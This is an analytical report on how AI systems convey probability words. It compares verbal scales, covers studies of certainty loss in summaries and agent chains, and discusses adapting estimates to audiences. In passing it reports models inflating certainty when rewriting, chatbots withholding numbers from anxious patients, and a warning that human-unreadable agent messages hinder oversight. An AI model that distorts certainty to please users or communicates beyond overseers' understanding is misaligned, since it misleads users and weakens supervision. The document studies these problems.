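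A company could publish its scale of probability words on a help page, but few users would see it. People in the experiments looked up only about one word in eight when the table was a single click away. Publishing the scale is still worthwhile because it lets outsiders check the model's wording and calibration, but the company shouldn't assume users have read it.

A note under the answer, such as "'Likely' here means 55–80%," is visible without a click. If the answer contains only one probability word, the note should work almost as well as an inline number. In a long answer with five such words, the note becomes a table that the reader has to keep going back to. None of the experiments described here tested this format, so a company would need to test it on its own users.

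**Putting a number or range beside the word** has the best evidence behind it, but the figure should normally be the model's own estimate, not the word's defined range. Suppose an AI assistant estimates a 62% chance of a late delivery, which would lose $10,000. Renting a spare machine for $7,000 would prevent the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 70%. A manager who reads "likely" as 75% will rent the machine and be $800 worse off on average. "Likely (55–80%)" leaves the manager unsure because the range includes 70%, but "likely (about 62%)" shows that renting isn't worthwhile.

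If the model's estimate is rough, it can give a range, such as 55 to 70%, and say that this is its estimate. The probability word can stay if people already read it as roughly that number. The word is better left out when it conflicts with the number, as with a "common" side effect that 2% of patients get, because adding a word to a figure can raise patients' estimates of the risk.

Inline numbers don't clarify a vague event. "A 62% chance of delay" could refer to a delay of an hour or a month, so the assistant should also say what counts as late. Inline numbers also don't make a bad estimate more accurate, so a developer that hasn't checked the model's calibration on similar questions should say so or use a wide range. Putting a number on every hedge would make long answers tiresome to read, so it makes sense to keep numbers for claims that could affect a decision.

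**Giving a number only on request** keeps answers short and suits people who dislike figures. But users who think they already know what "likely" means have no reason to ask, and about half the people in the experiment with US definitions never used the link or pop-up they were offered. It also works only if the system gives a number when asked, which the medical chatbots tested in 2025 often didn't. The system should save its estimate when it chooses the word, because a number worked out from the word later may be different, as it was in the roundtrip tests.

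## Which scale an AI system should use by default

An AI system that puts numbers beside its probability words still has to choose the words, and a headline or spoken answer may have no room for the number. Its developer therefore needs a default verbal scale, or a good reason not to have one. The default applies when the user hasn't named a scale and the request doesn't imply one, which is probably most of the time.

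### Criteria for a default

A developer can compare the options on five criteria.

- The words should cover every probability. A scale with gaps, like the British one, forces a model to distort some of its estimates.
- The bands shouldn't overlap. When two words are both correct for one estimate, a reader can't tell why the model chose the one it did.
- The official meanings should be close to lay readings, because most users will never see the definitions.
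- The scale should separate small risks. One chance in 200 and one in 200,000 can justify very different decisions.
- Users should be able to compare answers from different products. If one chatbot calls a 57% chance "likely" and another uses the word for 88%, someone who consults both will think they agree.

No scale made only of words can meet all five, because people don't read any common word as a very small probability. Even "rare" means about 10% to the average lay reader. A developer could define a phrase as one chance in 2,000, but lay readers would take it to mean a much higher probability.

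A single company also cannot make probability words comparable across products. Companies would have to agree on a scale or independently adopt the same well-known one. Even then, the words would be comparable only if each company's model was well calibrated.

Two examples show how the options differ. In one, a model estimates an 85% chance that a shipment will arrive on time, and a shop owner will advertise a sale only if the chance is above 80%. In the other, a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 in 2,000 patients, or 0.05%, and a patient will take it only if the risk is below 1%. The right choices are to advertise the sale and to take the drug.

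| Policy | 85% forecast | 1 in 2,000 drug risk |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed scale | "Likely", "very likely" or "probably" | "Rare", "very rare" or "unlikely" |
| IPCC scale | "Likely" | "Exceptionally unlikely" |
| US intelligence scale | "Very likely" | No word |
| UK intelligence scale | "Highly likely" | "Remote chance" |
| Scale built from readers' answers | "Very likely" | "Very unlikely" |
| Numbers first | "About 85%" (very likely) | "About 1 in 2,000" |

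### What coarse words cost

A word replaces an estimate with a band, so even a reader who knows the scale perfectly loses some information. Squared error is one way to measure the loss. If an event's true probability is p and the reader believes it is q, then:

expected squared error = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part comes from chance and remains even when the reader has the right number. The (q − p)² part is the error added when the reader has the wrong one. Suppose a model correctly estimates 67% and writes "likely", and a reader who knows the IPCC scale assumes the middle of its band, 83%. The expected squared error rises by 0.16², or 0.0256, from 0.2211 to 0.2467. Someone who ignored the forecast and assumed 50% would have an expected squared error of 0.25, so the reader gains almost nothing from a correct forecast.

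Friedman and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on their tournament forecasts, which covered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They replaced each forecast with the middle of its band and compared the average squared error, known as the Brier score, before and after. Before rounding, the average score was 0.153 for all forecasters and 0.093 for "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year. The table shows how much the error rose.

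| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, average | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven US bands | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' averages look extreme partly because their original errors were tiny on many questions, so a small increase in error is a large percentage increase. The medians better reflect a typical question.

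The position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. The US scale and the equal-band scale both have seven bands, but the US bands are much narrower at the ends. Rounding to the equal bands raised the superforecasters' error by an average of 86% in the lowest band (0 to 14%), but by only 2% in the middle band. If one word covers both a 1% chance and a 10% chance, a forecaster who can tell them apart can't convey the difference with that word.

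These results assume every reader picks the middle of the right band. Real readers often don't, and their mistakes can add much more error than rounding does. Rounding that raises an error of 0.153 by 0.7% adds only about 0.001, while a reader who misjudges a word by 10 points adds 0.01. Once a scale has about seven well-placed bands, a developer will usually gain more by choosing words that people read correctly than by adding more bands. Better forecasters lose more accuracy from rounding, though, so the loss from any verbal scale will grow as AI forecasts improve.

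The tournament also can't settle the matter for long-range forecasts, because people made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Distinctions between probabilities may be less meaningful for events ten years away.

### Leaving the words undefined

The simplest policy is to let a model use probability words as people ordinarily do. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, came close to this. It told models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. By default, they were to use conversational language, and to give percentages or confidence intervals only if a user or developer asked for them.

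OpenAI's suggested phrases included "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a best guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and "I don't know" when the model had no best guess. OpenAI attached no numbers to them. "I believe" is close to "we believe", which Friedman and colleagues count among the vaguest phrases in intelligence writing because it suggests only that a claim is more likely true than false, as a scale with two bands would.

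OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. If the outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1 points, the model should answer without a hedge when its chance of being right is above 71%. If a confident wrong answer scores −3 instead of −1, the threshold rises to 93%. Both sets of points fit the ranking, so a user can't infer from it how likely an unhedged answer is to be right.

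OpenAI treated uncertain quantities differently from the model's own uncertainty. For quantities, it recommended round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges. One example answer gave 100 to 150 as the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age. Under these rules, a model could have told the patient that the drug harms about 1 in 2,000 people, because that is a fact about the drug. It would normally have expressed the 85% shipping forecast in words.

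OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. The new one is organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what a model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The default against percentages comes from the 2025 version and may no longer apply. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

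The argument for leaving probability words undefined is that readers rely on context and seldom look at a table, so a definition changes little. Models have also learned the words from human writing, and the better ones usually give them fairly typical meanings. Most hedges in everyday conversation don't affect an important decision. If all this is true, a fixed scale would make answers stiffer and help few people.

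Each of these points has some support, but they justify the policy only for answers that nobody will act on. With no fixed scale, one product may call the 85% chance "likely" and another "very likely", and the shop owner may advertise the sale after one answer but not the other. A model that calls the drug reaction "rare" uses the correct European term, but a patient who reads the word as 10% will overestimate the risk by a factor of 200 and refuse the drug. Nobody can check the model's calibration, either, if its probability words are undefined.

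It would be easier for developers to choose in advance what their model's probability words mean than to work it out afterwards. Duan and colleagues worked out the meanings afterwards with VOCAL, but the values changed with the model and the subject, and some made no sense as a scale. Eikema and colleagues trained three small models to follow a fixed table of words, so there is no obvious technical barrier to choosing the meanings first.

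### Adopting the IPCC scale

In 2024, some AI safety researchers discussed using the IPCC's terms in their field, mainly for position papers and public statements about risk. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. Many people who disagree with experts about a risk are honestly confused about what the experts are claiming, so clear and consistent terms would help.
2. One set of terms shared between fields is better than a new set for each.
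3. The IPCC's terms are the natural choice, because climate scientists have used them for decades on a very controversial subject and refined the ones that proved unclear.
4. Researchers who write about risk more often want to say that a chance is at least 66% than that it lies between 56 and 70%.

The proposal was about how researchers write, and its last two premises are weaker for a chatbot. Decades of use show that authors can work with the scale, but readers have often misunderstood it, even with the table available. A minimum such as "at least 66%" suits a researcher who knows little more than that, but if a model has already estimated 85%, giving only the minimum would leave out useful information.

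The researchers also noted that the scale cannot separate a 99.9% chance from a 99.99% one, and that catastrophic risks may require such distinctions at either end. The proposed solution was to give numbers in those cases. Others suggested always putting the range or estimate in brackets after the word, so that no convention needs explaining. Supporters of the IPCC's terms agreed that this was often better, and that a number alone was usually best. Another suggestion was the UK scale, which is familiar from British government documents and has no overlapping bands.

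The main technical problem with the IPCC scale is that its bands overlap. A model could avoid this by always choosing the narrowest of the main terms that applies, which would limit "likely" to chances between 66 and 90%. But a user who looked up the word would still find "66–100%". If the model's estimates are spread evenly between 66 and 90%, a reader who assumes the midpoint, 78%, adds an average of 0.0048 to the squared error. A reader who assumes the midpoint of the published band, 83%, adds 0.0073, about 50% more.

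The IPCC's word for the 85% forecast, "likely", would probably mislead the shop owner. People typically read it as 70 to 75%, below the 80% needed to justify advertising the sale. A shop owner who knows that the IPCC's range starts at 66% would be unsure whether to advertise.

The scale does better with the drug, because "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%, and a patient who knows that will correctly take the drug. No other verbal scale in the comparison leads to that answer. But patients who don't know the definition may well read the phrase as several percent, and most won't look it up.

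### Adopting an intelligence scale

Intelligence analysts and chatbots both answer one-off questions on many subjects, often from incomplete evidence, and usually need to say roughly how probable something is. The IPCC, by contrast, designed its scale for findings that large teams have reviewed. An intelligence scale is therefore a more natural model for an AI system's own estimates, especially if the scale's words mean roughly what the public thinks they mean.

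But the intelligence agencies use different scales, so a developer still has to choose one. The British scale has gaps and includes the widely misread term "realistic possibility", and NATO's has only five grades.

The US scale has a word for every chance from 1 to 99%, and its bands overlap only at their end points. It uses "very likely" instead of "highly likely", for which the British and NATO definitions conflict. Its bands also seem closer than the IPCC's to how lay readers understand the words. For the shipment, the US scale gives "very likely", which people in the medical studies read as 84% on average, so the shop owner would probably advertise the sale without seeing a table.

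The scale is weakest at low probabilities. It has no word for the drug risk because its lowest band starts at 1%. A model that used the nearest term, "remote", would imply a risk 20 to 100 times the true one, and the patient would refuse the drug. The US "unlikely" also matches ordinary usage poorly, because it covers chances up to 45% and most people take it to mean 30% or less.

A developer could reply that these faults are easy to work around. The model could state risks below 1% as numbers and avoid using "unlikely" by itself for chances between 30% and 45%. It would no longer follow the US scale exactly, but it would use each US word only within its official range, so a user who knows the US definitions could still rely on them.

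### Building a scale from readers' answers

A developer can retrain or instruct a model to use a different scale, but can't do the same with millions of users. If most users will never look at a definition, a probability word means in practice whatever they already take it to mean. Researchers can measure that meaning and divide the probability range into bands that match it as closely as possible. If the model uses those bands, readers don't have to learn a new scale.

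Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such scales from survey data in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For the IPCC's terms, they used answers from about 350 Americans for each of four phrases. Each person gave the lowest value, best estimate and highest value they associated with the phrase when it appeared without context.

Ho's team tried two ways of turning the answers into bands. The "peak" method uses only the best estimates. It sets the boundary between two neighbouring phrases, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", where the distributions of their estimates cross. The "curve" method turns each person's three answers into a triangular membership function. If L is the lowest value, B the best estimate and U the highest value, the phrase fits a probability x to this degree:

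fit = (x − L)/(B − L) when x is between L and B

fit = (U − x)/(U − B) when x is between B and U

If someone gives 60% as the lowest probability for "likely", 75% as the best and 90% as the highest, the word's fit is 1 at 75%, 0.67 at 70% and 0 at 60%. The researchers averaged these fit curves across people for each phrase, then matched each probability to the phrase with the highest average fit.

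| Phrase | IPCC band | Peak method | Curve method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

The researchers then tested the bands on people in Britain and Australia who read sentences from IPCC reports with the IPCC's own table available. Of their best estimates, 40% fell within the peak-method bands and 43% within the curve-method bands, but only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's bands. The published confidence interval for the Australian figure, 29 to 38%, doesn't contain 25%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, but even 38% would be below the results for the new bands.

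Little of the improvement comes from the new bands being wider and so easier to hit by luck. Random answers would fall within the new bands 25% of the time on average, because the four bands divide up the whole range, and within the IPCC's bands 22% of the time. By this measure, the IPCC scale did only slightly better than chance.

The new bands would still make an odd default because they allow a model to call a 45% chance "likely", which few people would accept. The survey included no phrase for the middle of the range, so the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" cover it. The boundaries therefore depend on which other words are on the list, as well as on how people understand each one.

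In a second study, Ho and colleagues used a larger set of eight phrases. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each multiple of 10% fitted each phrase, and again built bands from the results. The curve method gave more sensible boundaries, including 50 to 80% for "probably" and 80 to 90% for "very likely". When the researchers tested the bands on 27 British analysts, 79% of the analysts' judgements matched the bands, compared with 53% for the US scale.

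That comparison is unfair to the US scale in two ways. The 53% average includes a score of 4% for "realistic possibility", a phrase the scale doesn't contain. Without that score, the average is about 60%. The US scale also scored 0% for "remote chance" and 12% for "almost certain", whose bands are 1–5% and 95–99%. If the British analysts also rated only multiples of 10%, as the Canadians did, hardly any of their answers could have fallen within such narrow bands.

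Ho's team also made a shorter list without those two phrases. On that list, the US scale matched 81% of judgements, the two sets of bands built from analysts' answers matched 78% and 79%, and the British scale of the time matched 55%. The sample was small, and the researchers assumed that "even chance" would score 100% on the scales that included it. But for the common words, the study gives no reason to think a new scale would suit analysts better than the existing US one.

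A scale built from answers also fails to distinguish very small risks from larger ones. The drug reaction would be "very unlikely", which covers everything up to 15%. A patient who took the middle of that band, 7.5%, as the risk would overestimate it by a factor of 150.

Products would also be harder to compare if each company surveyed its own users and published its own bands. Companies could share one survey, but people read words differently in different contexts, so no single set of bands would fit every subject. Reader data is probably more useful for testing an existing scale and finding where a model should add a number, such as for chances between 30 and 45%.

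### Giving numbers first

The alternative is to communicate probability mainly with a number and use a word only to help people understand it. Readers use numbers in the sentence itself and mostly ignore definitions given elsewhere. Numbers can express any probability without overlapping, and they can distinguish 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 200. They also mean the same thing in every product, so companies don't have to agree on a vocabulary. In both examples, the user makes the right choice without looking anything up. Friedman and colleagues similarly recommend adding numerical estimates to verbal descriptions of uncertainty in foreign policy.

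Friedman and colleagues tested the usual complaint that such numbers are more exact than the judgement behind them. They quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than greater conviction. For each of 375 questions, they rounded the forecasts into two equal bands, then three, and so on, until rounding no longer made the typical forecast significantly worse. This took 6.1 bands on average, and more than seven for 42% of the questions.

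The result supports using numbers, but only to limited precision. Seven grades were enough on most questions, and the study gives no evidence that a forecaster can tell 84% from 85%. The forecasters seem to have known this, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of 5%. A model can round too. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves its estimate by at most 5 points and adds an average of only about 0.0008 (0.1²/12) to the squared error. "About 85%" or "80 to 90%" is precise enough for the shop owner and doesn't look like a measurement.

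Even forecasters without special talent can make useful distinctions. Untrained people who worked alone were the worst group in the tournament, but their errors still rose by 15% when the researchers rounded their forecasts to two bands. Practice and a one-hour course in probability predicted who benefited most from precision, while education and skill with numbers didn't.

A more serious problem for AI is that the model's estimate may be wrong, and users could trust a number more than a vague phrase. But a defined probability word has the same problem, and an undefined one hides the error without correcting it.

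An AI system should give a number when its uncertainty would or should influence the user's behaviour, which is OpenAI's 2025 test for expressing uncertainty at all. A model that isn't sure which of two films a user would prefer can just say "I think", but it should give a figure if the user is deciding whether to advertise a sale or take a drug.

For the words that accompany a number, the US scale is the best starting point, but a model should use a term only where its official meaning matches how lay readers understand it. "About 85%, so very likely" is fine. For a 40% chance, the model should write "about 40%" without adding "unlikely". It should also leave "rare" out of the sentence about the drug, because the word could make readers misjudge the risk even though the sentence gives it as "1 in 2,000".

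When a headline or spoken answer has no room for both a word and a number, the model can use the US word alone for most chances between 1 and 99%. For chances between 30 and 45%, or below 1%, it should give only the number.

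## Adapting to the audience and passing on other people's words

An AI system can choose any probability word that fits its own estimate, but when it summarises a report, it has to work with words that someone else chose, usually without seeing the numbers behind them. If a British analyst estimates 12% and writes "highly unlikely", a reader learns only that the chance is about 10 to 20%. The system's default scale doesn't help here, because the analyst's word already has an official meaning.

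The system can keep the source word, replace it with a word from its own scale, or keep it and add the source's band.

### A briefing from three sources

Suppose a shipping company considering a depot at a foreign port asks an AI assistant for a short briefing. A British assessment calls a coup within a year "highly unlikely". A NATO assessment uses the same phrase for an attack on the port within a year. An IPCC report says heavy rain in the region will "likely" become more frequent by 2050. For each source word, the table gives the typical reading, taken from the median answers to Kucharski's quiz, and the replacement, taken from the US scale.

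| Source word | Typical reading if kept alone | US replacement | Kept with its band |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK "highly unlikely" | 5% | "Very unlikely" | About 10–20% |
| NATO "highly unlikely" | 5% | "Very unlikely", "almost no chance" or no word | Below 10% |
| IPCC "likely" | 75% | "Likely", "very likely" or "almost certain" | 66–100% |

If the assistant keeps only the words, it will probably write that a coup and an attack are both "highly unlikely", and the company will assume that the two risks are equal. The assistant can replace the British phrase with the US "very unlikely", because the British band lies within the US one. To replace the other two phrases, it would have to guess where in each band the authors' estimate lay, and the company couldn't tell that guess from the authors' judgement.

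The third method gives a slightly longer but much clearer briefing: "British analysts consider a coup within a year 'highly unlikely' (about 10 to 20% on the UK scale). NATO considers an attack on the port within a year 'highly unlikely' (below 10% on NATO's scale). The IPCC considers it 'likely' (at least 66% on its scale) that heavy rain will become more frequent by 2050."

Suppose the company can insure against a $300,000 loss from each event for $30,000 per policy, which is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above 10%. The bands show that it should insure against a coup but not an attack. If it treats the risks as equal, it will get one of the decisions wrong. If the true chances are 15% for a coup and 5% for an attack, either mistake costs $15,000 on average.

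Bands also let the assistant combine the judgements. The chance of a coup, an attack or both must be at least 10%, because that is the lowest chance of a coup. It can be at most 30%, which is the highest chance of a coup plus the highest chance of an attack. These limits hold however closely the two events are connected.

Naming the scale in the brackets shows readers that the range defines the word and wasn't calculated for this port. If a document doesn't name its scale and the assistant can't identify it, the assistant should quote the word and say that its meaning is unclear. It should also repeat any confidence ratings.

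Some official terms that sound like probabilities have no numerical range attached. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer and red meat as "probably carcinogenic". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite the alarm over processed meat as a failure of risk communication, because the agency hadn't made clear that it was rating whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the chance. An assistant that passes on "probably carcinogenic" should explain that the phrase describes the strength of the evidence.

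### Rewording a leaflet for a patient

Suppose a European medicine leaflet lists headache as a "common side effect", and a patient asks an assistant to put this in plain language. "Common" officially means that the side effect occurs in 1% to just under 10% of patients, but lay people take it to mean 59% on average, so the assistant shouldn't use the word without the official figures.

Other words don't work well either. People read "unlikely" as about 18%. They read "rare" as 10%, which is closer, but the same leaflet uses "rare" for side effects that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people get, so a patient who looked for headache under that heading wouldn't find it.

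Adding the band, as in "common (1 to 10%)", is better than using the word alone. But a word beside a figure can still raise patients' estimates of the risk, so the assistant should probably start with the figure: "At least 1 but fewer than 10 in every 100 people who take this medicine get headaches. The leaflet lists this under 'common'." The second sentence helps the patient find the entry. The leaflet experiments put the word and the figure together, so a developer would need to test this order on patients. If the information for doctors gives an exact rate, such as 3%, the assistant should use that instead of the band.

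The briefing needs the source's exact word because the company may want to quote the British assessment or compare it with the next one. The patient reading the leaflet mainly needs to know how often the headaches occur.

### How rewriting changes certainty

A person's own notes are harder to reword, because they don't come with a scale. In Ballon's example of the vaccine email, the assistant's draft changes the doctor's "unlikely" to "a meaningful risk", and she only glances at it before sending it unchanged. The assistant couldn't know what she meant by "unlikely", but it could have kept the word.

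That example is invented, and its assistant makes a risk sound larger. In tests of real models, rewriting has more often removed doubt. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and also rewrite the findings as news and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, its ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did, although people often disagreed with each other.

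Even simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Rewriting them as news changed up to 75%. Rates for the radiology sentences were lower, at 13 to 38%. Most models made claims sound more certain about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. Larger models weren't consistently better. In the news rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano.

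Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of changed findings fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the average certainty looked about right even though about two in five findings had changed.

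*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents. A program labeled 9,184 mentions of medical conditions with one of five levels of certainty, which distinguish phrases such as "likely pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia". The models then wrote summaries for other clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. They kept the original level for 43 to 46% of the conditions they mentioned in the summaries and 34 to 39% in the patient versions. About two in five became definite statements. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty raised the share that kept the original level to 56 to 63% in the summaries and 43 to 48% in the patient versions.

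Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions included 33% of the conditions and kept the level for 34% of those, so only about 11% of the original judgements reached the patient intact. Some of the omissions were probably sensible, since patients don't need every detail. Some apparent errors may come from incorrect labels, because reviewers found only 82% of a sample of labels correct. But misunderstanding the words can't explain all of the loss, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 78% of the time when Du and colleagues asked it directly for the level of a phrase.

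Counting the hedges missing from a summary can exaggerate how much uncertainty was lost. Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, had GPT-4 summarise 150 articles and found that about half of the uncertainty expressions in the matching passages carried over. But the summaries were less than a quarter as long as the articles. They contained 2.7 uncertainty expressions per 100 words, compared with 1.5 in the articles, so GPT-4 cut these expressions less than the rest of the text. A more useful check is whether each claim in the summary is as certain as in the source.

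Summarizing can also change the style of hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that in summaries of Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges became less frequent and formal ones somewhat more frequent. A speaker's casual guess could therefore sound like a careful expert's judgment.

Developers can add a check before the user sees the summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a model that grades summaries six questions about certainty, including whether likelihoods match the source in size and wording. For official scales, ordinary software can do part of this check by finding each probability word in the source and confirming that the summary gives the same word and the correct band.

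### Translation between languages

European medicine leaflets are the easiest case for translation, because regulators have fixed the frequency terms in every official EU language. German leaflets, for example, use "gelegentlich" for side effects that affect 0.1% to just under 1% of patients. The word ordinarily means "occasionally", but the official English term is "uncommon", so an assistant that translates it literally no longer conveys the official definition.

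If no official translation exists, the assistant can use a natural phrase in the new language, followed by the original word and its numerical range. A Japanese reader of the NATO assessment would then see a Japanese phrase for "highly unlikely", the English original and "below 10%". Budescu's 24-country study supports including the range, because readers' interpretations were more consistent across languages when the range was included.

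Relying on the phrase alone is risky. In tests by Tang and colleagues, translating "we doubt" into Chinese changed one model's reading of it by 65 points. Belem and colleagues tested rewriting only in English and note that hedging conventions vary considerably between languages, so their error rates may not apply to translation. A developer would have to test each pair of languages separately.

### Chains of AI agents

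Certainty can change again each time one AI agent passes text to another. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models paraphrase their own output five times. After one round, 20% of Claude Haiku 4.5's paraphrases of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five rounds 40% did. For the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

Agents that use different scales can introduce errors even if each step looks reasonable. Suppose one agent reads the British "highly unlikely" (about 10 to 20%) and correctly converts it to the US term "very unlikely" (5 to 20%). A second agent, working on a climate report, reads that term in its IPCC sense and writes "a chance of no more than 10%". The final report then attributes this figure to the British analysts, even though it excludes almost all of their original range.

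*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents have trouble expressing confidence in ordinary language and that small errors can build up along a chain of agents. One remedy is to attach numbers to messages. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents that debate a question and attach a confidence value to each answer, so that later agents can decide how much weight to give it.

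*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that another confidence score isn't enough and proposes passing on a representation taken from the first agent's internal state, which could preserve doubts that a single number leaves out. But people couldn't read this representation directly, and *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that communication humans can't understand would make agents harder to supervise.

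A plain record of a source's probability word is simpler and easier to check. It can contain the exact word, the institution, the probability band, the event and the period, with any estimate by the agent in a separate field. It should also identify the original document. Otherwise, if two agents summarise the same British assessment, a third could mistake their summaries for independent evidence and become too confident.

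### Adapting the AI's own estimates

An AI system has more freedom with its own estimates, and there is a good case for adapting them to the reader. If a model estimates that 4% of patients will get a side effect and calls it "common", a pharmacist will understand the word correctly, but a patient will probably overestimate the risk many times over. People adapt too. Ulmer and colleagues note that how people express uncertainty depends on social hierarchy, personal preferences and the relationship between speaker and listener, as well as on the probability.

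One objection is that the system may misjudge the audience. A question full of medical terms could come from a doctor or from a parent who has been reading about a child's illness. Adapted answers are also harder to compare. If a pharmacist and a patient discuss what the same chatbot told them, "common" and "unlikely" will seem to conflict even if both words stand for 4%.

The most serious objection to adapting to the audience is that people may hear what suits them. A system that adapts to an anxious patient or an optimistic manager could make bad news vaguer than it should be. In the 2025 tests by Jackson and colleagues, chatbots were already less likely to give a number when the patient sounded anxious. In British intelligence, PHIA forbids a similar distortion, saying analysts must not shape an assessment to fit a policy preference.

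A common reply is that the system can change the words but keep the number the same. This largely answers the first two objections, because a parent whom the system mistakes for a doctor will still see 4%, and two people can compare figures even if their explanations differ.

Two people may get different impressions from the same estimate if it is framed differently. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a product launch will be late. It could tell a cautious engineer that there is "a 30% chance of delay" and an eager sales director that there is "a 70% chance of launching on time". The system should therefore keep the event, the period and the framing the same for everyone, as well as the estimate, or give everyone both framings. It can still adapt the technical terms, the amount of explanation and the format, such as "4%" or "4 in 100".

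Developers can test whether a model follows this rule by asking the same question many times with different descriptions of the user. If the average estimate differs between users by more than chance would explain, the model is changing its judgement as well as its wording. When there is no room for a number, the model should use its default word for everyone, because readers have no fixed figure to compare.

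### Asking what the user means

Kejriwal suggests that a system should ask what the user means by a vague word, or at least show how it interprets the word. In the doctor's case, the assistant could ask, "Roughly what chance do you mean by 'unlikely'?" It could instead write the email and add a note that it took "unlikely" to mean 1 or 2%. The note is quicker but easier to miss, and this doctor only glanced at the draft.

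The assistant should ask what probability the user means by a word when the word is the user's own, has no official definition and could affect someone's decision. In a casual email, the question would be annoying, and the assistant can keep the word. It should also keep the user's wording if they don't have a number in mind, since pressing them for one could produce a figure they don't believe.

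Asking users who will read the text is more useful than asking which official scale they prefer, since most people don't know any of the scales. It also reduces the risk of guessing the audience wrongly. But an agent in the middle of a chain often can't ask the original author anything, which is another reason to pass on the exact probability word from the source.

### The Alan Turing Institute's study

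British intelligence analysts who use AI face both tasks, because they have to interpret a system's output and then express their own judgement in official terms. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied this problem for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also gave 16 senior officials an election security exercise that used results from a fictional but technically plausible AI classifier.

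The officials examined the AI results much more critically than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect events than to explain what caused them, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew less were left out of parts of the discussion. One admitted to knowing too little about AI to decide with confidence. The exercise was small, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them, so it is only modest evidence of how they would act in a real crisis.

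Hughes and colleagues called on PHIA to write guidance that sets standard terms for the limitations of AI and specifies when analysts should tell decision-makers they have used AI. They also recommended giving everyone the same plain assessment, with technical details available on request, which adapts the explanation to the reader without changing the judgement.

They proposed that analysts first summarise a model's technical measures as accuracy and consistency, then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help analysts choose a word from the British scale and write the confidence statement. But accuracy alone can't determine the right word. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of fake social media accounts and 5% of real ones. If 1% of all accounts are fake, a flagged account has a 15% chance of being fake, which is "highly unlikely" on the British scale. If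 half of all accounts are fake, the chance is 95%, or "almost certain". Guidance would therefore have to tell analysts to consider the base rate too.

The UK government responded on the day of publication, in April 2024, with *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, in which the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider the findings". PHIA's public standards and the UK government's explanation of its probability scale, both from March 2025, don't mention AI. PHIA doesn't appear to have published the guidance on wording since then, although it could have issued some privately.

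Later public work has concentrated on other recommendations. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), from the same Turing Institute centre, examines the market for services that check AI systems. Two essays from June 2026 deal with training. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argues that analysts urgently need to learn how to evaluate AI results, and its companion, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, says that most analysts get little training in what those results represent.
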